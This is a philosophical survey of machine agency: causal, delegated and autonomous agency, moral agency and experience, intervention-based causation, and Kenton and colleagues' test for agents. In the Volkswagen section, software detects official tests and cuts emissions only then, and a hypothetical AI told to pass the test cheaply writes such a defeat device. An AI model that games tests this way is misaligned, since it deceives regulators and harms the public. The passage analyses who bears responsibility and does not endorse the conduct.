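# Causal, delegated and autonomous agency, and which machines have each

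## Three meanings of "agent" and the question of experience

In philosophy, an agent is a being that can act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. When people apply the word to machines, it has more than one meaning. A refrigerator's thermostat, for example, affects what happens in the kitchen by keeping the food cold. It does this on behalf of the owner, who would otherwise have to watch the temperature and run the motor herself. It also does this "on its own", since nobody has to tell it when to start the motor. People have used each of these three descriptions as a reason to call machines agents.

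In a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's 2014 collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman identified three conceptions of agency in the literature on artefacts. An artefact is a thing that people make for a purpose, which here includes software. Under *causal efficacy*, an agent is anything that makes a difference to what happens. Under *acting for*, an agent performs tasks for someone else or represents them. Under *autonomy*, an agent is something that can think, decide and intend, and acts accordingly.

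Johnson and Noorman warn against confusing these three conceptions. The word "autonomous" can change meaning partway through an argument, since engineers use it for working without immediate human control and moral philosophers use it for governing one's own conduct. Someone might reason that a program books flights for its user without supervision, that it is therefore an autonomous agent, and that autonomous agents answer for what they do. Each step sounds natural, but the second uses the engineer's sense and the third uses the philosopher's. Johnson and Noorman hold that working independently is not enough to give a thing moral standing. They do not claim that the three conceptions pick out three separate kinds of thing. One device can fall under several of them, as the thermostat does, and what a person can choose depends partly on the artefacts around her.

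### The dispute over artefacts as moral agents

Johnson and Noorman drew these distinctions in response to a dispute about whether artefacts can be moral agents. In traditional ethics, as Kroes and Verbeek describe it in their introduction, people morally judge acts and agents, but never the things that agents make or use. On this view, it is a category mistake to call a speed bump morally good or a gun morally bad. Calling the gun morally neutral is also a mistake, because it still treats the gun as something that could have a moral quality. A number of philosophers had objected that artefacts strongly influence how their users see the world and behave in it. Some concluded that artefacts are agents of a kind, and others went further, claiming that they are literally moral agents.

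The contributors to the volume disagreed. Philip Brey argued that calling artefacts agents damages the moral image of human beings and blurs the line between actions, which we explain by reasons, and events, which we explain by causes. Luciano Floridi, in *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, defended a "mind-less morality", in which an artificial agent can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility.

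Johnson and Noorman take a position between these two. They accept calling an artefact a moral agent if this means that it affects morally important outcomes, or that people have given it a task with moral consequences. They reject the term if it means that the artefact has the autonomy on which human responsibility rests. One practical reason they give is that people behave differently when they expect to answer for their machines, so we should keep holding designers and users to account. This is a good reason to keep doing so, but it leaves open whether some future machine could govern itself in the relevant way. Their case against that possibility rests mostly on the complaint that its defenders start by using "agent" as a metaphor and end by claiming that machines have the status of moral agents.

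Fabio Tollon has since disputed the third conception in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* He accepts causal efficacy and acting on another's behalf as unproblematic, but objects to "autonomy" in both its engineering and moral senses. He argues that the engineering sense misdescribes how developers build such systems, and that the moral sense brings the unsettled debate about free will into a discussion that doesn't need it.

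### Agent, moral agent, responsibility, moral concern

Much of the disagreement arises from terms with similar meanings. *Being an agent* requires only the capacity to act. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma counts both people and dogs as agents, although only people can deliberate about their reasons. A tree is not an agent because its leaves do not grow as a result of any act by the tree.

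Being a *moral agent* requires more than acting. Toddlers act but are not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts (Semler 2025, *Moral Agency without Consciousness*). Definitions differ on what else is required. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders define moral agents as all entities that can in principle be sources of moral action. Semler requires a "genuine" source of moral action, meaning an entity that can act from moral reasons and can be morally responsible for what it does. A self-driving car that kills a pedestrian might satisfy the looser definition but not the stricter one, so two people could agree about everything the car did and still disagree about whether it is a moral agent. Behdadi and Munthe (2020) reviewed this literature in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* and found the key concepts so confused that it is often unclear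 whether opponents are addressing the same question.

*Being responsible*, in the moral sense, means being a fit target for praise or blame. It differs from causal responsibility, which a burst pipe can have for a wet floor. It also differs from being a moral agent, even for those who tie the two closely, since a competent adult remains a moral agent even if she escapes blame for an act that somebody forced on her. Floridi and Sanders separate the two entirely. For them, one can identify a machine as the source of a moral wrong without holding it responsible.

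Philosophers call a being that *has a claim to moral concern* a moral patient. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, separates this from moral agency with the example of a phone that misbehaves. We can ask whether the phone did it on purpose and is to blame, and also whether we would wrong the phone by beating it with a stick. The answers to these two questions can differ, since most people now think that we can wrong a dog but few think that it can act immorally.

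The usual ground for moral concern is experience. Torrance (2014) ties it to the ability to have conscious states of satisfaction or suffering, and contrasts this with the "social-relational" view, on which a being's moral status depends on how a society comes to treat it. Some philosophers also hold that only moral patients can be moral agents. If they are right, a machine that cannot suffer cannot be a moral agent. Tollon rejects this link, which needs its own argument because the capacity to suffer harm seems different from the capacity to do wrong.

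### The standard theory of action

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry begins with a broad sense in which things act on one another whenever they enter into causal relations, so agents are virtually everywhere. This is close to agency as causal efficacy. Philosophers usually mean something narrower, which they explain through intentional action. Suppose you intentionally turn on the light and, in doing so, alert a burglar you didn't know was there. On the influential view of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, alerting the burglar is still something you did, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light".

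Davidson also laid the groundwork for what is now the standard theory of action, which holds that an action is behaviour caused in the right way by the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. For example, your desire for light and your belief that pressing the switch will turn it on together cause your hand to move. They also make the movement reasonable from your point of view. Davidson at first thought that an intention was just a desire and belief of this kind. Most philosophers of action now treat intentions as separate states with a distinct role in planning and guiding action.

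One of Davidson's cases shows why the words "in the right way" matter. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, so he forms the intention to loosen his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands go slack and the rope slips. His intention caused the movement he intended, and yet he did not perform an action. Philosophers have offered several accounts of what went wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the problem as the most serious and persistent one for the theory.

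The theory is difficult to apply to machines. A thermostat has a temperature reading and a setting that it works to maintain. Whether these amount to a belief and a desire depends on what beliefs and desires are. Some philosophers, such as Daniel Dennett, think it proper to ascribe them wherever doing so yields good predictions, and they have no obvious reason to deny them to artificial systems. Those who require inner states that really represent the world must first settle the harder question of whether machines have such states.

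The standard theory of action differs from both the "standard account" of agency that Tollon's thesis attacks and the "standard view" of moral agency that Behdadi and Munthe discuss. Tollon takes his "standard account" from Himma and reads it as requiring that an agent be conscious. Behdadi and Munthe's "standard view" requires consciousness, rationality, and free will or autonomy. The standard theory of action has no such requirement. It refers to mental states and what they cause, and leaves open whether the agent feels anything.

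### Three kinds of state

The question of whether it matters that an agent feels anything recurs throughout the debate. Behdadi and Munthe report that most participants assume humans have experiences and machines do not. On that assumption, machines lack any kind of agency that requires experience, however capable they become.

A *phenomenal state* is one that feels like something to be in, such as the pain of a burnt finger or the experience of seeing a red wall. Some phenomenal states, such as seeing a square, are neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

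A *functional state* is a state we identify by its causes and effects. When you touch a hot stove, the heat puts you into a state that makes you pull back your hand, cry out and be careful around stoves afterwards. We can describe the state in this way without saying whether it hurts.

An *intentional state* is a state that is about something. Tollon's example is the desire for an almond toffee milkshake, which is directed at a milkshake. "Intentional" in this technical sense does not mean "on purpose", so a fear of spiders is intentional even though people don't choose to have it.

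The same state can fit more than one of these descriptions. Your desire for the milkshake is about something, leads you to go to the shop, and may come with a felt craving. People disagree about whether the feeling is ever essential to the other two features.

### The functional-duplicate test

We can apply that point to any proposed condition for agency by imagining a being that meets the condition and then its functional duplicate, a system with the same inner causes and effects and the same behaviour but no phenomenal states. Philosophers call such a duplicate of a human being a "philosophical zombie", a figure that David Chalmers discussed in 1996. As Semler describes it, the zombie screams and snatches its hand from the stove but feels no pain. If the duplicate still meets the condition, the condition does not require experience. Otherwise it does, and whoever proposed it should give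 a reason for that requirement. Semler uses a similar test, in which she imagines a team that can equip a robot with any sophisticated capacity except consciousness, and asks whether the result could be a moral agent.

Some conditions for agency clearly do not require experience. If a cook can chill soup, a duplicate of the cook that lacks experience can chill it just as well. The conditions in the standard theory of action are less obvious, and Semler considers belief, desire and intention separately. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport for Zurich because of that belief, without the belief feeling like anything. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling a pang of wanting. A person can intend to raise her arm without noticing the intention, even if the arm feels heavy as it goes up. Desire is the hardest of the three cases because some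 philosophers analyse it in terms of pleasure. Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure is an effect of the desire and so cannot be the desire itself.

These cases involve people, who have experiences at other times. They show that a belief can guide action without being felt at the time, but not that a being that never felt anything could have beliefs. To support that further claim, Semler turns to the leading theories of belief, which variously identify believing with having inner representations, with patterns of behaviour or with causal role. None of them mentions feeling, so an opponent has to reject them all. Some opponents do. Semler cites Friedman and Kahn, who claimed in 1992 that intentionality requires the experience of psychological states. If they are right, the duplicate has no beliefs and never acts, though on the more widely held theories it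 acts just as we do.

The test also helps identify conditions in which one word covers two different requirements. Suppose somebody proposes that a moral agent must be capable of remorse. The duplicate has remorse if the word means the state that blame causes and that leads to apology and better conduct, but not if remorse has to feel painful. Whoever proposes the condition has to choose between these meanings before anyone can say whether a machine meets it.

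Some philosophers, including Dennett, deny that a being could work exactly as we do and lack experience, so they think the duplicate is impossible. They can still ask a weaker question, which is whether the condition as stated mentions experience or only function. Even if the duplicate meets a condition, that is no evidence that a thermostat or a language model meets it. We imagined the duplicate with all of a human being's functional organisation, and these machines may have too little of it.

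The test also cannot show whether an actual machine has experience. The duplicate and the original are defined as behaving and working alike, so observing their behaviour or inner workings could not tell them apart. The same difficulty arises among people, where it is called the problem of other minds, because each of us infers the experiences of others from what they do and say. Tollon thinks it reasonable to stay agnostic about experience in machines. He argues that since we cannot verify inner mental states even in one another, we should not make them a necessary condition of moral agency.

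But something can be a condition even if it is hard to check. Sincerity, for example, is part of what makes testimony honest, even though it is hard to check whether a witness is sincere. Behdadi and Munthe find in Johansson's work a way to accept Tollon's premise without his conclusion, which is to treat anything that shows the usual outward signs of beliefs, desires and perhaps consciousness as if it had them. Someone who does this can keep experience in the definition of a moral agent and go by behaviour when applying it.

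## Causal efficacy: making a difference to what happens

If agency is causal efficacy, a thermostat is an agent because it makes a difference to what happens in the kitchen. Harder cases require a definition of "making a difference". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and manipulability* (2008) surveys theories that offer a useful one by treating causes as means of manipulating their effects. In a simple form, X is a cause of Y if changing X alone would, in some circumstances, change Y.

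The word "alone" rules out misleading correlations. Suppose a dial on the refrigerator door shows the temperature inside. The dial reads low whenever the food is cold, but jamming the needle at a low reading would not keep the food cold, so the dial is not a cause of the cold.

Peter Menzies and Huw Price based their 1993 version of the theory on free human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this basis as inadequate and says the theory is better stated in terms of an *intervention*, a notion used by Judea Pearl and James Woodward. Roughly, an intervention is a change to X that affects Y only through X, whoever or whatever makes the change. Lightning burning out the thermostat counts as much as an owner unscrewing it. This matters for the debate about artefacts because a definition based on human action would link every cause to people from the start.

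### The refrigerator as an equation

Let C = 1 if the food stays cold and C = 0 if it doesn't. Let S = 1 if the thermostat works, P = 1 if the power is on, and D = 1 if the door is shut. In a warm kitchen the food stays cold only if all three conditions hold, so

C = S × P × D

When everything is in order, C = 1. If the thermostat fails and the motor never starts, S drops to 0 and C drops with it. Changing S alone has changed C, so the thermostat is a cause of the food's staying cold. But whether it makes a difference depends on the power and the door:

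| Power (P) | Door (D) | C if the thermostat works | C if it fails | Does changing S change C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

During a long power cut, the food gets warm whether or not the thermostat works. But the definition requires a difference only in some circumstances, so one case where the thermostat affects what happens is enough.

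The definition can also handle backups. Suppose the owner checks the temperature and would run the motor by hand if the thermostat failed. The thermostat still makes a difference, because if it broke and the owner did not step in, the food would spoil. When the thermostat breaks, the food stays cold only because the owner acts differently.

### Do artefacts need people to have effects?

In their chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's collection, Johnson and Noorman claim that artefacts have causal efficacy only in combination with humans. Their example is Johnson's refrigerator. It keeps food cold only if she plugs it in and pays her electricity bill, and only if the employees of Dominion Virginia Power come to work. When we call the box in her kitchen "the refrigerator", we single out one part of a large system of people and things, and we easily forget the rest.

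We can add these people to the equation. Let B = 1 if Johnson has paid her bill and W = 1 if the power company's employees are at work. If the power is on only when both are true, then P = B × W, and so

C = S × B × W × D

The thermostat now makes a difference only when certain people have done their part, so the claim is true of this refrigerator.

The claim is not true of every artefact if it means that people must be doing something at the time. A landmine can explode many years after the soldiers who buried it have gone home. Johnson and Noorman allow that artefacts can operate far from people in time and space, so they probably mean only that people designed the artefact, made it and put it to use. That is true of artefacts almost by definition, and it explains how the landmine got into the field, but it doesn't show that anything people do at the time contributes to the explosion.

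Artefacts also have effects in which people have no interest. Suppose an abandoned refrigerator slides into a stream and diverts the water into a field, as a boulder of the same size would. Johnson and Noorman could answer that a refrigerator works *as a refrigerator* only when people behave in certain ways, and that in the stream it is only a lump of metal. This reply restricts their claim to artefacts that are doing what they are for, and the restricted claim is more plausible. Even then, people may have finished their part long before the artefact has its effect, as with the landmine.

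The owner's contribution in turn depends on the thermostat's, because shutting the door keeps the food cold only if the thermostat works. Similarly, Johnson and Noorman point out that a person who launches a computer virus could not have produced its effects without the computers and the network. Each factor in the equation makes a difference only when all the others equal 1, and the equation does not rank the human factors above the rest.

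Something else would have to supply the ranking. One suggestion is to rank people higher because they come earlier in the causal chain, as the owner did when she chose the refrigerator. But having a refrigerator also affects how often she shops and what she eats. Another suggestion is to give most weight to whatever departed from the normal course of events. We would then blame the thermostat if it broke on an ordinary day, and the strike if the power company's employees stopped work. This ranking would favour people in some cases and things in others.

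The differences that consistently favour people concern intention and responsibility. The owner shuts the door for a reason, someone can ask her to shut it, and she can answer for leaving it open. Anyone who wants to put the human contribution first has to argue from differences like these, since the owner and the thermostat are both causes.

### Intentions built into computer systems

In *Computer systems* (2006), Johnson argued that computers are more than neutral instruments because their designers' intentions are built into them. A search engine's programmers did not specify the results for every possible search, but they did design the process that produces them. The system is therefore "poised to behave" in certain ways when it receives input. Johnson calls this the system's "intentionality", meaning that people designed it to respond to certain inputs and produce certain effects, not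 that it has beliefs or desires.

Johnson illustrates the idea with a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designers nor the soldiers intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was in the field and why it explodes under enough pressure from any source. She concludes that we should not regard the explosion as a natural event unconnected to human action.

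Johnson takes the same view of a program that searches the Internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them, and learns which methods work best. After a while, its designer and user may not know exactly how it works. She holds that they have taken a risk with something they did not fully understand, and that they are still connected to the harm.

Tollon uses Johnson's argument to explain why we might call such a system an agent and not a tool. He says a hammer does not contain the specifications of its task and cannot perform the task unless somebody wields it. But Johnson contrasts artefacts with natural objects, such as a stick that somebody picks up and knocks against a rock, and she attributes built-in intentionality to artefacts in general. By that standard a hammer has it too, since somebody shaped its head to drive nails. The search engine differs from the hammer mainly in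 how independently it works, since it goes through many steps without anyone guiding each one.

Johnson calls computer systems "moral entities" rather than moral agents, meaning that they belong to the moral world because of what people have made them to do. In her view they lack mental states, in particular intentions to act that arise from freedom.

### Latour's symmetry between people and things

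The sociologist Bruno Latour went further than Johnson. He is a leading proponent of actor-network theory, which explains events through networks of people, artefacts and natural things, and calls all of them "actants". According to *AI, agency and responsibility* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2018), Latour asks whether a thing makes a difference to what some other agent does, and whether there is a trial that would let someone detect the difference. This is close to the test by intervention. For instance, to find out whether a speed bump is an actor, we could remove it and measure whether cars go faster.

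Brey (2014) explains in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* how Latour applies this idea to morality. A town that wants cars to stay under 30 miles per hour can post a police officer, put up a sign or build a speed bump, and all three enforce the same rule. When a driver fastens his seat belt, Latour attributes the good behaviour to the driver, the car with its flashing light, the engineers and the police together. In his view, saying that the driver did it only singles out one member of the network.

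The refrigerator equation supports part of this view, since it gives us no reason to leave out the thermostat or to put the owner first. But it represents only whether each factor did its part, and people and things may differ in every other way. For example, Brey points out that we can reason with a police officer about how she treats drivers, but we can deal with a speed bump only physically, by rebuilding or removing it. Peter-Paul Verbeek agrees with Latour that people and things produce moral actions together, but rejects the full symmetry between them.

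Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers object even to Verbeek's more moderate position. In their chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's collection, they note that we put the murderer in prison, and not the murderer plus his pistol. A defender of actor-network theory could reply that people created this division between humans and artefacts and could draw it differently. Even if that is true, there is a reason to draw it where we do, since prison can punish and deter people but not pistols.

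### Action schemes

Illies and Meijers agree with Latour and Verbeek that artefacts are more than neutral means to human ends, but they explain the influence of artefacts without calling them agents. Their main concept is the *action scheme*, the range of actions available to a person in a given situation, each attractive to some degree. Artefacts affect what people do by adding options or by making existing ones more or less attractive.

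A driver who is late for work comes to a speed bump. She can still drive fast, but that option is now less attractive because she risks damaging the car. How much less attractive depends on the rest of her situation. Illies and Meijers imagine that if her husband treasures the car and she is furious with him, the bump might lead her to speed up. They distinguish three contexts that shape her options: the physical context, such as the height of the bump; the social context, such as the cost of repairs; and the intentional context, which includes her beliefs, desires and emotions.

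Because these contexts interact in complex ways, artefacts often have effects that their designers did not expect. Manufacturers introduced energy-saving light bulbs to save electricity, but many people left their lights on longer because the bulbs made it cheap to do so. Verbeek had taken such unpredictability as a reason to grant artefacts some autonomy. Illies and Meijers reply that laws and diplomacy are just as hard to predict, and that we can explain the light bulbs' effect by how people's options changed.

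Illies and Meijers also use action schemes to say what designers are responsible for. A doctor who makes an ultrasound image of an unborn child is responsible for that action and its effects on the parents. But ultrasound also gives parents choices they did not have before, such as whether to seek treatment before birth or to consider abortion. Illies and Meijers say that doctors and the engineers who develop the equipment have a "second-order responsibility" for changing the parents' options, while the parents remain responsible for what they choose.

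Claims about such influence still need evidence that the artefact itself makes the difference. Illies and Meijers cite the architect Oscar Newman, who found more crime in New York's high-rise apartment buildings than in its lower ones. He thought this was because residents of lower buildings took more responsibility for their surroundings. But the tenants may also have differed in other ways, so comparing existing buildings does not isolate the effect of height. Alice Coleman likewise claimed that urban structures strongly influence behaviour, but Bill Hillier and others argued that many of her results were statistical artefacts and that the same buildings might have suited other inhabitants well.

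Action schemes are less helpful when an artefact affects the world other than through somebody's choices. Illies and Meijers hold that options a person doesn't know about are not part of her action scheme. A hidden landmine therefore doesn't change the action scheme of a child crossing a field, although it makes a terrible difference to what happens when she crosses. To describe that difference, we have to go back to the mine's causal efficacy.

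Tollon cites the same idea to support the opposite choice of words. He thinks it makes sense to speak of the "agency" of artefacts partly because they enlarge the range of actions available to people. So far, the two sides agree about what artefacts do but disagree about whether to call it "agency".

### The Volkswagen emissions software

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) discovered that diesel engines Volkswagen sold in the United States contained a "defeat device", the legal term for something that bypasses or disables a required part of a vehicle's emissions controls. Johnson and Verdicchio describe the device as software that used sensors to detect when a car was undergoing an official test. During the test, the software turned on equipment that reduced emissions by adjusting the catalytic converters and valves. In normal driving it turned the equipment off, possibly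 to save fuel or improve performance, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

The software clearly had causal efficacy, but what it made a difference to depends on what we compare it with. It ran the emissions equipment only during tests. Suppose Volkswagen had instead left the equipment on all the time, and that this would have kept emissions within the limits. The cars would still have passed the test, so by this comparison the software changed only how the cars ran and what they emitted on the road. Now suppose Volkswagen had left the equipment off all the time. The cars would have polluted just as much on the road but failed the test, so by this comparison the software changed only the test result.

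Johnson and Verdicchio argue that neither the software's effects nor the people's intentions alone can explain the fraud. They propose *triadic agency*, in which a user, a designer and an artefact act together. The user has a goal and delegates the task of achieving it to the designer, who creates an artefact that provides the causal efficacy needed. "User" here means whoever commissions the artefact, so Volkswagen's users were its top managers, not the drivers. The managers wanted cars that performed well and passed the EPA's test, and the engineers designed software that seemed to deliver both.

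Johnson and Verdicchio hold that all three were part of the agency that produced the fraud, but that only the people could be responsible for it, since only they had intentions. Which people were responsible was disputed. The managers said the engineers decided on their own to use the device, after realising that the engines would never meet the standards without significant investment. The engineers allegedly did not want to give their superiors bad news. But the managers acknowledged that they had set both goals, and Johnson and Verdicchio suggest that a corporate culture in which engineers feared failure may also have set the events in motion.

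If the managers had accepted lower performance or made it safe to report failure, the engineers might never have written the software. The managers may therefore have been a cause of the fraud under the intervention test, even if their story is true. Whether they were guilty depends on what they knew and intended.

Johnson and Verdicchio's triad leaves out some causes. The officials who designed a test that software could recognise also made a difference, and so did the makers of the sensors. Johnson and Verdicchio deliberately chose the user and the designer to trace responsibility for an outcome, and the triad is useful for that purpose.

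Johnson and Verdicchio also consider a version of the case that they regarded as futuristic in 2018. Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI and tells it to pass the test without making the car more expensive, and the AI writes a defeat device. The AI is now the designer, but they argue that it has only causal efficacy, because it is software and has no intentions. They therefore look for the responsible people in an earlier triad, in which the managers commissioned the AI and human engineers built it. Perhaps the managers asked for a system that would solve problems legally or not, or the engineers failed to ask whether it would have to obey the law. The argument assumes that a computer program cannot have intentions as people do, and Johnson and Verdicchio admit that they have no decisive evidence for this.

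### The objection that rocks and storms qualify

A storm that brings down the power lines, or a rock that falls on the cable, sets P to 0 and spoils the food in Johnson's refrigerator. If an agent is anything that makes a difference to what happens, then the storm and the rock are agents, and so is almost everything else. This broad definition raises Brey's worry about the moral image of human beings. People can choose to act on their beliefs and desires, whereas rocks and coconuts can only passively cause things to happen, and the word "agent" no longer expresses that difference if it applies to all of them.

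One reply, which Brey attributes to a 2004 paper by Thomas Powers and Johnson, appeals to design. They compared a speed bump with a pothole. Both make cars slow down, but only the speed bump has that function, which its designers intended. We can therefore explain what the speed bump does by giving a reason as well as a cause, which is why Powers and Johnson count it as an agent.

The reply excludes rocks and storms, but only by adding a condition to causal efficacy that concerns the speed bump's history, not its effects. If tree roots pushed up the road into exactly the same shape, cars would slow down just as much, and removing the ridge would let them speed up again. The reply also leaves out many of the effects that made people want to call artefacts agents. Nobody designed energy-saving bulbs to make people leave their lights on, so if artefacts are agents only in doing what their designers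 intended, the bulbs are not agents in this respect.

Brey adds that the reason belongs to the designers and traffic controllers, who intended the car to slow down. The speed bump itself intended nothing and has only what the philosopher John Searle calls "derived intentionality", a directedness that comes from people's intentions. On this account, the speed bump is connected to agents through its design but is not an agent.

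The philosophers Peterson and Spahn raised a similar objection to Illies and Meijers's account. Earthquakes change people's options just as artefacts do, so they argued that action schemes do not sharply distinguish artefacts from natural phenomena. Illies and Meijers reply that the distinction lies in responsibility, which arises only when an event has some link to intentional action. Nobody is responsible for an earthquake, but engineers are responsible for designing a nuclear power station so that its operators have enough options when an earthquake damages it. This reply is stronger than the one about speed bumps because it does not depend on the power station being an agent.

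Brey's own solution is to use a different term, "moral factor", for anything that helps to determine a morally important outcome or action, whether it is a person, an artefact or a natural object. A speed bump is an intentional factor in safe driving, and a pothole is an accidental one. With this term we can say everything that the conception of agency as causal efficacy was meant to express, including that artefacts are not morally neutral.

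We could also accept that rocks and storms are agents in this sense. Johnson and Noorman think that calling artefacts agents can draw attention to the decisions people make in designing and using them. That does no harm as long as nobody draws conclusions about intention or responsibility from it. But then "agent" means no more than "cause", and we need a further condition, such as having a goal, to distinguish a thermostat from a storm.

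### Causal efficacy and experience

Causal efficacy passes the functional-duplicate test because a duplicate has the same effects as the original. Like a storm, a machine without phenomenal states can therefore be an agent in this sense.

Johnson's 2006 paper lists five conditions for an action that is open to moral evaluation, and Johnson finds that computers meet all but the first. The agent must have internal mental states, including an intention to act; there must be an outward event, such as a bodily movement; the internal states must cause that event; the event must have an effect in the world; and the effect must be on a "patient", a being that the action can help or harm. For example, a computer's internal states can cause it to send a signal that turns off a life-support machine, and the patient dies.

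A functional duplicate of a human being meets the same four conditions. Whether it also meets the condition about mental states depends on whether a being without feelings can have beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler argues that it can. Johnson bases this condition on freedom and does not mention feeling. Experience may still matter to her fifth condition. If only a being with experiences can be harmed or helped, that condition requires the being acted on, rather than the agent, to be able to feel.

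## What separates an agent from a mere cause

A storm that brings down the power lines affects the food in Johnson's refrigerator as much as the thermostat does. The thermostat still seems closer to being an agent, because it works towards something and the storm doesn't. Several attempts to make this difference exact add a goal, or something like one, to causal efficacy, but none requires experience.

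*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A policy is the rule that takes a system from what it observes to what it does. The paper contrasts a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock can block the pipe as well as any valve, so good results alone do not show that a thing has a goal. If the firm learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably charge a different price. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, and water would get through.

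This criterion concerns what a system would do in other circumstances, so observing its actual behaviour is not enough. An earlier definition by Orseau and colleagues counted a system as an agent if assuming it had a goal made its behaviour shorter to describe. Kenton and colleagues object that such a definition may count a rock blocking a pipe as an agent, because the rock's actual behaviour perfectly fits the goal of blocking the pipe.

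### A mouse on the ice

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. With probability p = 0.75 it lands where it tried to go, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of finding the cheese is

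pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. Changing the ice or the usual place of the cheese can reverse the better choice:

| p | q | Chance of cheese if it tries right | Chance if it tries left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
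| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

An ordinary causal graph of this situation has two arrows. The mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. A graph of a ball rolling across the ice would look the same, since the ball's direction affects where it ends up, which affects whether it hits the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues distinguish the mouse from the ball by adding a *mechanism variable* for each ordinary variable, which specifies how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for position is p, the mechanism for getting the cheese is q, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. If the cheese starts appearing mostly on the left, a mouse that learns this will change its rule, so the graph has an arrow from q to the rule. The ball's direction doesn't depend on where the cheese usually is, so the ball's graph has no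 such arrow.

The experimenter must change where the cheese usually is over many trials, so that the mouse has a chance to learn. If the experimenter moves the cheese only once, after the mouse has settled into a habit, the mouse just goes to the wrong square. Changing the cheese's usual location is an intervention on a mechanism, in the same sense of "intervention" used for causes in general.

### How the algorithm finds an agent

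Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure for finding agents by experiment:

1. Take each pair of variables, including the mechanisms. Hold all the others fixed, vary one of the pair and see whether the other changes. If it does, draw an arrow. Here both p and q turn out to affect the mouse's rule.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, find out whether the system cares about the variable for its own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so it cares about its position only as a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, and the mouse still adapts to q.
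3. Check that the system adapts because of what its action brings about. If the mouse ended up in the same place whichever way it tried to go, it would have no reason to change its rule when the cheese moved. A rule that kept changing anyway would not be responding to consequences.
4. Where an arrow passes both checks, label the variable at its end a decision and the variable at its start a utility, which is what the decision aims at. Decisions and utilities connected by such arrows belong to one agent. If no arrow passes, the model contains no agent.

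The storm fails at the first step because the wind would blow in the same places even if a fallen cable affected the power supply differently.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under certain assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best available policy, though real mice and programs do not. Another is that no two agents share a goal. When a robot has exactly the same goal as the person it helps, the procedure wrongly merges them into one agent.

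### The thermostat with and without its designers

Suppose the refrigerator's thermostat runs the motor whenever the temperature rises above 4 degrees. Someone then rebuilds the refrigerator so that the motor warms the food instead of cooling it. The thermostat still starts the motor, the temperature rises further, and the motor never stops. The thermostat is not an agent, because its rule has not changed even though its actions now have the opposite effect. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a room thermostat connected to a heater that cools the room.

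The model can be extended to include the designers. If they had known that the motor would warm the food, they would have built a thermostat that switched it off when the food got too warm. So the rule depends on what the motor does, and it does so because of the consequences, since the designers would have no reason to prefer one rule to another if the motor didn't affect the temperature. The thermostat together with its design process is therefore an agent.

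The thermostat is the same in both models, but its classification changes because its rule is fixed in the first, whereas the second includes the people who would have chosen a different rule. The criterion also turns Powers and Johnson's distinction between a speed bump and a pothole into an experimental test. A town would not have built the bump if bumps made drivers speed up, but the pothole would have formed anyway.

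Brey's objection to Powers and Johnson applies here too. The designers do all the adapting, so we learn little from the second verdict about what the thermostat can do by itself. Kenton and colleagues accept much of this, and consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

They say something similar about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. During training, the program's policy adapts to the consequences of its actions. Most such programs stop adapting once developers end the training and fix the policy, so the training process is an agent but the finished program generally isn't.

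Language models are a harder case because they can respond to new information after training. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who develop the same causal approach, use Dennett's ranking of agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They think language models probably belong in the highest group, which learns from others, partly because users can teach them things in a prompt.

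*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tests this ability in language-model agents that work through a computer's command line. Each test takes a task with a known successful solution and changes the environment so that an assumption behind the solution no longer holds. The goal stays the same, and the agents have to discover the change for themselves. All the models did worse on the changed tasks, and those that were better at the original tasks were not reliably better at adapting. Telling the agents about the change recovered a substantial part of the lost performance, so some of the failures came from not noticing it. This matters because the causal criterion is whether a system would adapt if it knew that its actions had different effects.

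### Agency relative to a description

Floridi and Sanders held, before Kenton and colleagues did, that whether a system is an agent depends on how we describe it. They gave three criteria for being an agent. A system is *interactive* if it and its environment can act on each other. It is *autonomous* if it can change its state without an outside event directly causing the change, a weaker requirement than governing itself. It is *adaptable* if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

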